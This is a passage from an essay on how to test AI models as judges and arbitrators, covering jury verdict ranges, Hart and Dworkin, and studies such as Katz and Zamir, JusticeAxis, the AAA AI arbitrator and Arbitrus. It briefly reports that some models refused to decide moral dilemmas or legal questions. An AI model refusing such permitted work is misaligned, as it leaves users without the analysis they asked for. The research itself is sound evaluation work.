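Juries cannot do this because each case gets new jurors, which is partly why the permissible range is tolerable for them. A model brings the same leanings to every case, so a fair test has to look at its verdicts together. If juries decided 100 cases like the van's, they would find for the plaintiff between 50 and 70 times in about 95% of such runs, so a machine that never finds for the plaintiff is plainly not deciding as juries do. But this check needs real jury verdicts, the lay measure that the permissible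 range was supposed to replace. Detecting prejudice within the range takes a separate test, which repeats the case with the plaintiff's race changed.

### The edge of the range in *Scott v. Harris*

The test also assumes that lawyers can agree on which verdicts belong on the list. In 2001, a Georgia deputy clocked 19-year-old Victor Harris at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone. Harris drove off, and the police chased him for nearly ten miles, until a deputy named Timothy Scott pushed his car off the road from behind. The crash left Harris quadriplegic. Harris sued, and the legal standard was whether the force had been reasonable. The trial judge and the appellate court both thought a jury should decide.

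In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that police video of a car chase contradicted Harris's account so completely that no reasonable jury could have believed him. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the video resembled "a Hollywood-style car chase", and the Court put it on its website so that people could see for themselves. Justice John Paul Stevens, the dissenter, watched the same video and saw a much less dangerous drive. He pointed out that the lower-court judges had also seen it differently from the majority, and thought it likely that reasonable jurors could too.

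The legal scholars Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman (2009) took up the Court's invitation in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* and showed the video to a diverse sample of 1,350 Americans. A substantial majority saw it roughly as the Court had, but Black respondents, people on low incomes, residents of the Northeast, and liberals and Democrats were more likely to side with Harris. Kahan and colleagues objected less to the majority's view of the chase than to the claim that no reasonable person could hold another. They argued that by deciding the case without a jury, the Court had in effect called the members of identifiable communities unreasonable. They wanted judges to ask who the dissenting jurors would be before taking such a case from a jury.

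Even a modest minority siding with Harris makes it awkward for the Court to claim that no reasonable jury could find for him. If one person in four sides with him, about 97% of random twelve-person juries would include at least one such person (1 − 0.75¹²). The Court's claim must then mean that these jurors' view is unreasonable.

The Court could accept that and still defend the ruling. Some people will believe almost anything, so a view isn't reasonable just because a minority holds it. The survey respondents also could not discuss the video as a jury would. But the survey does undermine the idea that the video settled the question by itself. The people who disagreed may have watched it with a distrust of the police, which could be prejudice or the kind of experience that jurors are supposed to use.

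The two lower courts would have counted a machine's verdict for Harris as permissible, but the Supreme Court would not have. Whoever lists the permissible verdicts has to choose between these views. A test of doctrine would naturally follow the Supreme Court, but the machine would then be graded on whether its verdict matches how eight justices saw a video.

### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Hart and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a long argument about whether one of two verdicts is the right one even when everyone agrees that both are permissible.

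Hart thought that where a legal standard is indeterminate, the judge has discretion and must make a little new law, much as a legislator would. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Dworkin replied that "discretion" is ambiguous. A sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men for a patrol must use judgment and may find the choice difficult, but he can get it wrong, unlike a sergeant ordered to pick any five men. Dworkin held that judges in hard cases are like the first sergeant.

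Dworkin's best-known example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to get his inheritance. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, yet the court refused to let him inherit, because nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law, so a judge still has law to apply after exhausting the rules. In his view, the right decision is the one that best fits and justifies the community's past legal decisions taken as a whole. Finding it might require superhuman ability, so he imagined a judge called Hercules who had it.

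Dworkin also thought that Hart's view was unfair to the loser. If the judge makes new law in a hard case, the losing party pays for breaking a duty that did not exist at the time. Hart answered in a posthumous postscript that the loser had no settled law to rely on and so no justified expectation to disappoint. This partly answers the objection, but the van's owner might still ask why he should pay $40,000 for breaking a duty the judge has just created.

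Hart's side has recent support from Eric Alston and William Lehr's paper *On (Human) Adjudication*, discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They argue that legal standards rest on human values that people dispute and keep renegotiating, so judgment cannot be reduced to computation. One of their three kinds of difficult case is "imprecision", in which the facts are settled but the standard does not determine whether the defendant is liable. Dworkin would have agreed that such cases are difficult but maintained that they have an answer.

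If Dworkin is right, one of the two permissible verdicts is wrong, and the range is only a margin of error that appellate courts tolerate. A machine could then, in principle, outperform juries within that range. If Hart is right, neither verdict is a legal error. A machine's choice could still be wiser or more foolish than a jury's, but the more pressing issue is who authorised the machine to choose, because the law gave that power to the jury. Scoring more than half of the judges' answers in South Dakota as errors therefore makes sense on Dworkin's view, but on Hart's only if the case was not a hard one.

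Dworkin's theory does not provide a list of right answers, though. Hercules is imaginary, and two real judges who imitated him would often reach different results if their political convictions differed. Dworkin accepted this but insisted that an answer can be right even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. A researcher who wants to grade a machine against such answers has to argue for the right answer in each case.

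### Unikowsky's trials and the median judge

Adam Unikowsky, an American appellate lawyer, has come close to doing that. In 2024 he gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the briefs in the 37 argued cases the Supreme Court had decided so far that term and asked it to decide them. Claude agreed with the Court in 27 (73%). In the other ten, Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's.

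The 73% is less impressive than it sounds because the Court reverses about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews. A machine that always voted to reverse would have matched the Court in about 25 of the 37 cases. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) had four newer models forecast every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional measures exaggerated their performance.

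Unikowsky's opinion of the other ten cases is more interesting because he did not assume the Court was right. He compared the arguments and took a side, as Dworkin's theory would require. But this is one lawyer's opinion, and another might have found the Court more persuasive.

Unikowsky next tested Claude as an advocate. In July 2025 he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued before the Supreme Court, and had it answer the justices' actual questions. He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". Few people were better placed to recognise a good answer in that case, but he was grading Claude on questions he had already spent months thinking about. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) note that producing the audio took substantial editing, and they want the judiciary to run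 its own secure environment for testing such models.

Unikowsky would compare an AI judge with the median human judge rather than an ideal one. This is sensible, since the median judge is roughly what a litigant can expect. But finding the median requires ranking the judges, and a single case, as in the car accident experiment, does little to rank them. Each judge decided once and was either right or wrong, and 52% were right, so the median judge had a perfect score, the same as GPT-5.

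A better benchmark would give each judge twenty or thirty cases with agreed answers. Most of those would have to be cases like Wyoming's, because rules make answers easy to agree on, and strong models already do better than judges on those cases. In a case like the van's, the only median available is the majority's vote, and no score based on that vote could show that a machine had judged better than the majority.

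## Law against justice: six experiments

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, by the Israeli legal scholars Katz and Zamir (2026), reports six experiments using short invented cases, or vignettes, in which a legal rule pointed one way and fairness the other. The experiments collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people, and legal professionals including judges. When all participants decide the same doubtful case, researchers usually have to treat somebody's verdict as the right one. Katz and Zamir avoided this by choosing cases where law and fairness conflicted and not assuming that either was correct.

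### One instruction at a time

The people balanced law against equity, the legal term for fairness in the particular case, but the models did not. When prompted to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their written reasons. When prompted to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules.

Asking for written reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, though it did affect people. This is surprising because Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal, while sympathy did not. Perhaps a precedent matters more when it is the only law on the disputed point, as it was in that appeal, than when the case already contains a clear rule. When Katz and Zamir asked the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, the models became somewhat less formalist but remained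 far more rigid than people.

One could take this as good news, since the model followed its instruction to apply the law, while people who let fairness influence them under the same instruction arguably did not. But a court often needs to consider both law and fairness, and asking a model to do so may not work. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, repeating each one between 25 and 100 times. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for her organs. A utilitarian counts the lives saved, while a deontologist holds that nobody may trade one life for others.

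The models were much more utilitarian than people. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds, and GPT-3.5 often refused to decide at all. The newest of the three, o3-mini, followed the deontological instruction faithfully but did not balance the two views when prompted to.

Telling whether a machine is balancing law against justice is harder than it looks. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a rule bars appeals after 30 days and a woman files hers on day 31. Four versions of the case give her different excuses, and each decider either accepts or rejects the appeal.

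| Her excuse | People who accept the appeal, out of 100 | Rigid machine, 100 runs | Balancing machine without noise, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She forgot | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Her train was cancelled | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Her child was in hospital | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| She was in a coma | 95 | 0 | 100 |

In the cancelled-train case alone, the two machines look identical, and both look stricter than people. The 30 acceptances reflect disagreement among 100 people, 70 of whom did not accept the appeal, rather than moderation in each person's view. A machine that weighs the excuse exactly as the typical person does will give the same answer every time, so it will look more extreme than a crowd.

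Katz and Zamir found far less noise in the models than in people, which could explain some of the apparent rigidity, but probably not all of it. If a model had weighed the woman's excuse and found it too weak, the excuse would probably have appeared in its reasoning, but justice was absent from the models' reasoning as well as their decisions.

### Newer models and real criminal cases

Stronger models have since replaced the three that Katz and Zamir tested. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these newer models on real criminal cases, with a design that distinguishes two kinds of error. Law professors and practising lawyers prepared three judgments for each case: the one the court actually gave, one that applies the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one that argues from the story on legal grounds that the record does not support. The researchers then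 checked which judgment each model's disposition and sentence were closest to. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases, out of 128.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
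| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models rarely miss, and when they do, they still lean towards rigidity. GPT-5.6 missed only eight times, and Gemini's seven rigid misses against five in the other direction are no evidence of a lean. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, leaned away from rigidity when they missed.

This formalism is much milder than what Katz and Zamir found, and better models may be part of the reason. The task also differs, because a criminal court is normally supposed to consider the circumstances when choosing a sentence. A model can therefore respond to the circumstances and still follow the law, whereas Katz and Zamir's vignettes made the two conflict.

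*JusticeAxis* uses the court's record as its answer key, so it tests agreement with judges. If a court was too harsh on a desperate shoplifter, a machine that gave a just judgment would lose marks, and a rigid one might gain them.

### Comparing shifts instead of answers

Katz and Zamir present their study as a method for evaluating models where "no demonstrably single correct answer exists". The researcher writes a case in which the rule and fairness conflict, gives it to lay people, professionals and a model, and then changes one thing, such as the instruction, the precedent or the requirement to give reasons. The researcher then compares how much each group's judgments change and how widely its members disagree.

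Comparing a model's verdicts with people's can show that the model ignores something people care about, or that a change of prompt matters more than a change in the facts, but not that people strike the right balance. If 40 professionals in 100 would depart from a rule and a model never does, we can't tell from those figures whether the 40 were wise or soft-hearted.

In Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, Katz proposes grading discretionary decisions on five dimensions: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Most of these are easy to apply to the late appeal. A consistent machine gives the same answer each time, and a persuasive one gives reasons that convince a reader. Accuracy is difficult to apply because the machine's answer has to be compared with a right one.

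The same experiment tests for bias and sensitivity. A researcher changes one feature of the case and sees whether the decision changes. We call a changed decision bias if the feature is the woman's race and sensitivity if it is her coma, so the researcher has to know which features ought to matter before choosing between the two terms.

### Justice as a measure

One way to find out what ought to matter is to ask people under better conditions than a quick survey. Rawls set aside judgments we make with hesitation, when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer. He called the judgments we make in favourable conditions considered judgments. A researcher could give people a week with the late appeal, have them compare all four excuses and write out their reasons, then grade the machine against their decisions. This goes further than the corrected verdict, which removes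 only the influences that the law rejects.

According to Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, legal psychologists already know that sympathy affects decisions less when people write the decision down, take time to deliberate or sign a declaration of impartiality. Katz tested whether instructions on how to interpret a rule also make a difference. In one of four vignettes, people decided whether leaving out plastic containers of drinking water counted as "littering". The water was for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. The 300 lay participants favoured the more sympathetic party in all four vignettes, and the 339 legal practitioners did so in two. Both groups were less swayed by sympathy when told to read the rule for its plain meaning than when told to consider the drafter's intention or good policy.

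Reading for plain meaning is a better condition for judging if sympathy is an error. But a person who thinks that leaving water for thirsty hikers really is different from supplying smugglers will say that the instruction narrowed people's view. Comparing cases side by side has a similar problem. Engel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought it less permissible to divert the trolley when they had also read a version where the only way to stop it is to push a man onto the track. The second case might have clarified their thinking about the first or biased it.

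Considered judgments are most useful in extreme cases. Nearly everyone would hear the appeal of the woman in a coma, whether they decided quickly or slowly and whether or not they saw the other three versions. If the question is what would be just, we can be about as confident as ethics allows that a machine that refuses to hear her appeal is wrong. People would probably still disagree about the cancelled train after a week of reflection.

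Another possibility is to ask moral experts, as Judge Frank would have liked to do in *Repouille*, but experts disagree and change their minds. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1985 that a bystander may divert the trolley, and in 2008 that a bystander may not. If her view were the standard, a machine that always allowed the bystander to divert it would have passed in 1985 and failed in 2008. Courts disagree too. An American court accepted in *United States v. Holmes* (1842) that killing an innocent person can be lawful when nothing else will save one's own life, and an English court rejected that idea in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884).

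Experts mainly offer arguments. Thomson's reasons in 2008 may be better than the earlier ones, and anyone can read both and decide. But a test designer who does that is no longer deferring to an expert and has to defend the chosen answer like anyone else.

### Tests that need no answer key

A third approach compares pairs of cases and doesn't require knowing the right answer to either. If two cases differ only in something irrelevant, the answers should match, and if they don't, at least one is wrong. Sun and colleagues found the race effect among model jurors this way.

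A machine that rejects every late appeal passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. So a researcher also needs pairs of cases with a relevant difference that should change the answer. A machine fails if it treats an appellant who was in a coma the same as one who forgot the deadline, even if nobody is sure how to treat one whose train was cancelled.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) applied the first half of this approach to five models. It tested for the halo effect, in which prestige improves people's judgment of someone's other qualities, and the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think people morally better because they have been wronged. The models showed a weaker halo effect than people do and a stronger virtuous victim effect. Results varied considerably between models and between runs, and some models, especially Claude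 Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, built similar tests for legal argument. They took 15 questions on which appellate judges had split, so there was no answer key. Five questions each came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. One set of models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and another set decided between them. Swapping the order of the arguments should not change the outcome.

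How an advocate's skill should affect a judge is less simple. Suttle and Lillis argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion, since otherwise hearing the parties is pointless, but should not simply side with the more convincing advocate. A better lawyer may win by writing more smoothly or by finding a point the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis therefore separate an argument's legal content from its rhetorical form. This helps, but it does not settle how much arguments should sway a good judge.

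### Hardship as a bias and as a reason

A vignette that Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie gave to judges shows why that earlier decision matters. An immigrant had pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport, and the judges were asked whether this was forgery of an identification document. In one version, he had come to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. In the other, somebody had hired him to track down a person who had stolen from a drug cartel. His purpose influenced the judges' answers.

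Katz classes this as sympathy bias. The father's reason for needing the visa might affect his sentence, but the question was only what counts as forgery, and his reason can't change that. On this view, a machine passes if it gives the same answer to both versions.

The grades are reversed in Katz's work on contracts, summarised by Bar-Ilan University. People sometimes waive their rights, or even share a loss, when the other party faces genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right, a difference Katz calls an "empathy gap".

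Responding to hardship counts as a bias in one study, and failing to respond counts as a defect in the other. These positions are compatible because the same father's hardship can matter to one question and not to another. A judge interpreting a criminal statute owes everyone the same reading of it, whereas a business deciding whether to enforce its contract is free to be generous. But this is a moral view about what judges and businesses owe people, and it did not come from any of the experiments.

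| Question | Does the hardship count? |
|---|---|
| Did he forge an identification document? | No, on Katz's view |
| How long should his sentence be? | It may |
| Should a business share his loss if he can't perform a contract? | Some people think so, and GPT-4o almost never does |
| Must he return money that a bank paid him by mistake? | In Israel, a judge may excuse him if repayment would be unjust |

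A critic could reject even the first answer. If Hart was right that lawmakers don't fully know what they want until a case arises, a judge might reasonably doubt that the legislature meant its forgery provision to cover this father. If the wording is unclear, the better reading may be one that spares him, but that reading must also spare the man sent by the cartel.

Almost no one disputes that a defendant's race and the order of the arguments should not affect a verdict, and for these factors, tests without an answer key are as good as any measure of justice we have. For hardship, it is more honest to publish the size of the effect without labelling it right or wrong. A court that learns a model excuses 60 in 100 late appeals when a child was sick, and none when a train was cancelled, can decide whether it wants that.

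### The objection from mandate

Even a perfect measure of justice wouldn't settle whether a court should act on it. Suppose the legislature considered an exception for illness when it set the 30-day limit, and voted it down. A judge who hears the woman's appeal anyway overrules the people voters elected to make that choice, and voters can't easily remove the judge. Engel and colleagues accept that the law need not match what most people think is right, but they want institutions with a democratic mandate, rather than the companies that design the models, to decide when it should differ.

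The objection is stronger against machines than against judges. A judge at least holds an office, and a lenient one affects a limited number of cases. A company that trains a popular model could change how every court that uses it treats late appeals. It is also unclear whose idea of justice the model would apply. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports that in the breach-of-contract experiment, telling a model to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 more willing to recommend breach by 24.4 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro less willing by 21.0. GPT-5 recommended breach every time either way.

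Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, raises the worry that a machine could reproduce a judge's reasoning perfectly and still not produce law. Nobody doubts that an operation performed perfectly by a robot is surgery, but the authority of law may depend on people having deliberated about it. Better tests could not remove this doubt, because Avery's machine is assumed to pass them all.

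The objection limits what courts may do, but a researcher can still call the result unjust. It also complicates normative correctness, which concerns the decision a judge ought to reach. The woman may deserve a hearing even though the judge ought to refuse it out of respect for the legislature. In that case the outcome is unjust but the decision is normatively correct, and a test that scores only how fair the outcome is to the woman would wrongly penalize the judge.

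But legislatures often ask judges to decide what is just. Mondaq's *The Future AI and the Erosion or Evolution of Judicial Discretion* explains that Section 2 of Israel's 1979 law on unjust enrichment lets judges excuse someone from repaying a benefit when the circumstances make repayment unjust. A judge who refused even to consider a recipient's hardship would be ignoring the statute. "Reasonable care" and "good moral character" are less explicit, but no judge can apply them without deciding what people owe one another. A machine that applies such laws rigidly has no mandate to do so.

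This reply works for standards but not for the 30-day limit, and many laws lie between the two. Irish law required applicants for citizenship to have lived in the country continuously for a year, and a High Court judge read this as forbidding any absence. In *Jones v. Minister for Justice and Equality* (2019), the Court of Appeal rejected that reading as too literal and accepted a policy that allowed up to six weeks of travel. The court assumed that the legislature had meant something sensible, and did not claim a power to override the statute.

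The reply also leaves open who received the mandate. Legislatures that wrote these standards had human judges and jurors in mind. Suttle and Lillis observe that we appoint people we expect to decide well, and that we expect the decisions to be their own. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen similarly object to judges asking a model what a law's words ordinarily mean, because the model's prediction of many people's opinions, biases included, then replaces the judge's own decision about what the law is.

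A legislature could respond by expressly authorising a machine to decide cases, or by letting judges consult one and take responsibility for the result. It might also be tempted to write fewer standards. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* predicts that AI adjudication will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", meaning discretionary moral judgment, to "codified justice". If that happens, machines will seem to follow the law better each year, partly because legislatures will have stopped writing laws that require the judgments machines make badly.

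Katz and Zamir's two instructions, to follow the law or to do justice, differ only when the law is a rule. Under Israel's Section 2, a judge follows the law by asking what is just. A researcher could give a model that section, describe a father who spent a mistaken payment on his daughter's operation, and instruct the model only to follow the law. If the model ordered him to repay without considering his hardship, it would have failed to follow the law as well as to do justice.

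## An AI arbitrator and the approval of lawyers

Two companies can agree to let a machine decide their dispute through arbitration, whereas a legislature would have to authorise a machine to decide lawsuits in court. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private person's decision, called an award, instead of a judge's. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that has run such cases since 1926, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. A human arbitrator has to approve every award it drafts. Some legal scholars would go further and make expert approval the test for whether a machine may act as a judge at all. Expert approval differs from agreement with judges because the experts read the machine's reasons before they give an opinion.

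### Contractors, owners and 1,500 old awards

The AI arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes, such as those between a contractor and a building's owner, that can be decided from documents alone. The American Arbitration Association's fact sheet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) answers "Not yet" to whether it suits complex or subjective cases. But construction contracts are full of standards. An arbitrator may have to decide whether a builder worked in a "workmanlike" manner or had "substantially" finished a house.

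The association built the tool on OpenAI's models. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), it trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with experts' help. A model trained on awards should learn how arbitrators write and which arguments they accept. It is less likely to learn what influenced their decisions but was left out of the awards, a gap that Posner calls the paradox of the official story.

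The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the process, to which both parties must agree. The claimant pays $2,500 and files arguments and evidence, and the other party responds. The program summarises each party's filings, and the parties can correct the summaries. The program also selects the human arbitrator from the association's list. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes the next steps. The arbitrator clicks through a series of screens, confirming or editing the key issues and commenting on the program's analysis of each. The program then drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.

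The parties never see the draft. Under the rules it is a "preliminary decision", and the association holds the human arbitrator responsible for catching any mistakes in it.

### A disagreement rate without figures

In its one claim comparing the tool with people, the association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the program's decision as with another human arbitrator's, but it gave no figures. That would be impressive if arbitrators rarely disagree with one another, but much less so if they disagree in a third of cases.

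Even with figures, the claim would leave out which way the program leans. Suppose that, of 100 construction disputes, 60 are clear and 40 are doubtful. All arbitrators decide the clear ones alike, and in each doubtful one an arbitrator is equally likely to favour either side. Any two arbitrators will then disagree in about 20 disputes. A program that decides the clear disputes correctly and favours the contractor in all 40 doubtful ones will also disagree with a typical arbitrator in about 20, but contractors will win about 20 more disputes than they would before human arbitrators.

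It also matters whether the arbitrators had already seen the program's draft. Someone who reads a competent draft first is likely to end up closer to it than someone who starts from the documents, so an arbitrator who has seen the draft should disagree with the program less than two people working separately would disagree with each other.

Very little evidence from real disputes was available at first. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) noted that the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. The association's October 2025 fact sheet already gave figures for speed and cost, 20–25% less time and at least 35% less money, and attributed them to early testing. These figures are relevant to whether a small builder can afford to bring a claim, but they do not measure whether the right party wins.

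### No appeal for an ordinary mistake

After an award, a party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator may not reconsider the decision itself.

A court will not usually reconsider it either. The Federal Arbitration Act, the American statute that makes most arbitration agreements binding, lets a court set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident partiality, a refusal to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator's exceeding the powers the parties granted. Ordinary legal error is not on the list. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that the list is complete and that parties cannot add to it by contract. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands, "however good, bad, or ugly". (Some federal courts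 make a narrow exception for an arbitrator who knew the law and deliberately ignored it.)

A doctrinal error has at least two chances of being caught in court but only one in arbitration. If a trial judge applied the wrong state's law to a car accident, as many did in Klerman and Spamann's experiment, an appellate court could correct the mistake, whereas an arbitrator's award would stand despite the same error.

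This is sensible because parties often choose arbitration to get a quick and final answer, and a mistaken arbitrator harms only the parties to that case. That reasoning is weaker when one program drafts every award. If it misreads a common clause about delays, the same error can recur in every dispute about that clause. The association keeps awards confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice the pattern. Parties can agree to an appeal before other arbitrators, but the AI Led Rules do not provide for one. The 1,500 awards used in training also came from this system, so they may contain legal mistakes that no court had reason to point out.

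The remaining safeguard is the human reviewer. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's comment, observes that this safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators examine the underlying documents instead of following the program's output. But careful reading takes up time the tool is supposed to save, and an award is due five business days after the parties finish commenting on the summaries.

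A losing party would have little chance of finding out whether the arbitrator reviewed the draft carefully. It does not see the draft, so it cannot tell what the arbitrator changed. By accepting the rules, it has also promised not to call the arbitrator as a witness in court. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes how a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

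In *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, the American Arbitration Association answers complaints about opaque machines by saying that people already accept opaque human decisions despite decades of research on their flaws. That is true, and it is a good argument for testing both human and machine decisions. The program is far easier to test, but only the association can do it, since it holds the drafts.

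### Arbitrus and its hundred scenarios

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, describe Arbitrus, a rival system that automates a whole arbitration. They say it "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now" and cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Gandall and McLaren run the company that makes it.

To support the claim, they had Arbitrus decide 100 hypothetical disputes and graded its opinions. They found no hallucinations (invented material), no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These results are useful because lawyers and even judges have embarrassed themselves with invented citations. But an opinion can be complete and cite only real cases while awarding the money to the wrong party. Showing that Arbitrus does "just as well" as a human arbitrator would require comparing their decisions, and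 the three counts don't include that comparison.

A hundred cases is also a small sample for detecting rare errors. If Arbitrus invented something in 3% of its opinions on average, it would still write 100 opinions without an invention about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). So the test is compatible with Arbitrus inventing something in up to about 3% of its opinions.

Gandall and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on accuracy. They compare a contract to a constitution for a very small country whose citizens may choose their own judge. If both parties want a cheap and predictable decision and know that a machine will make it, they have agreed to something like Hart's game of scorer's discretion, in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. The loser cannot complain that the machine departed from what a jury or a court would have decided, because the parties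 did not ask for either.

This works for two companies with lawyers, but less well for people who accept an arbitration clause in a contract they could not negotiate. It also assumes that the parties wanted the machine's own interpretation of a term like "reasonable delay". Most would probably say they wanted the ordinary meaning and expected the machine to identify it, in which case the machine can be wrong.

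The other serious argument is cost. Gandall and colleagues estimate that a very efficient human arbitrator who charges $500 an hour and spends 21 hours on a dispute costs $10,500, or 14% of a $75,000 claim. Bridget McCormack, who led the American Arbitration Association when it launched its tool, told Feiner that most small and medium-sized American businesses can't afford any legal help. Without a machine, these businesses may get no decision, so even a somewhat unreliable one could be an improvement.

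### Volokh's panel of expert readers

Volokh had proposed a way to test such systems in 2019, when no program could write a good legal opinion. In his Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, a computer and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of, say, ten experts then evaluates the work without knowing who produced it. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average person. It need not match the best performers, because a machine usually replaces an ordinary worker. A computer meant to serve as a Supreme Court justice would have to match the kind of experienced appellate judge whom presidents consider for the job.

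For decisions about law, the panel would grade opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh imagines a program that writes the best argument for each possible result and then picks the most persuasive one. He reasons that if the program persuades the experts, they have concluded that its result is correct. Findings of fact would need a different test, which is a large exception for construction disputes because they often depend on who caused a delay or whether a roof leaked before the owner altered it.

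The weak point is the inference from persuasiveness to correctness. A reader who finds an opinion convincing has seen the best case for one side, written by the judge who ruled for it, and might have found the opposite opinion just as convincing. In the 40 doubtful disputes, a program that always favours the contractor could write a persuasive award every time, and the panel would have no reason to fail it.

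It would help if the program wrote the best award it could for each side and different experts read each version. If they approved both equally, their approval would mostly reflect the quality of the writing and would be little evidence of who should have won. Approval would be stronger evidence if the experts accepted one version and rejected the other. Volokh's program does something close to this internally when it compares the possible arguments, but here people would make the comparison.

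Volokh also argues that if judges regularly adopted the opinions an AI assistant drafted for them, it would make sense to let the assistant decide cases. The association's system will produce a record of how often arbitrators approve or rewrite its drafts. But a high approval rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators are too busy to review them carefully. In the second case, letting the system decide alone would remove a check that was already failing.

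Among practical problems, Volokh worries most about hacking and about litigants who exploit glitches in a program. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a web page, advertises a Resolution Simulator that runs on the same technology as the arbitrator and gives one party a non-binding forecast before it files a claim. A lawyer who tried twenty versions of an argument in the simulator would learn which works best on the program, whether or not it would persuade a person.

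### Sixteen contracts professors

The closest study so far to Volokh's test concerned the teaching of contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 American law professors who taught contracts from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others, and two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40.

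The professors next compared pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. When comparing an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI answer 75% of the time. Each of the 16 professors preferred the AI answers on average. They also marked 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning.

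The AI systems won about as often on questions that required applying a vague standard as on questions with a clear answer. This is the study's most relevant result for machine judgment because it suggests that a model can discuss open-ended law in a way that specialists respect. Salinas and colleagues chose Google's systems because Google had made particular efforts to adapt its models for education. They later had another AI model compare a wider range of systems. Every system beat the professors on average, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked first.

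But an answer to a student has a different purpose from a verdict. A student who asks whether a promise is enforceable may be best served by hearing both sides, and Salinas and colleagues accept that two opposite answers can both be excellent. An arbitrator has to decide whether the owner must pay. The professors compared answers of roughly 90 words, with no evidence to weigh and no money at stake. They had also aimed to write each answer in three minutes or less without looking anything up, whereas an arbitrator has days.

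Salinas and colleagues checked whether the AI answers won because of their style. Of the features they measured, only length was associated with winning more often, and all the features together predicted fewer AI wins than occurred. They infer that the content was probably also better, which is plausible and supported by the difference in harmful answers. But they measured features such as question marks and sentence difficulty, so they could have missed other ways an answer can sound authoritative.

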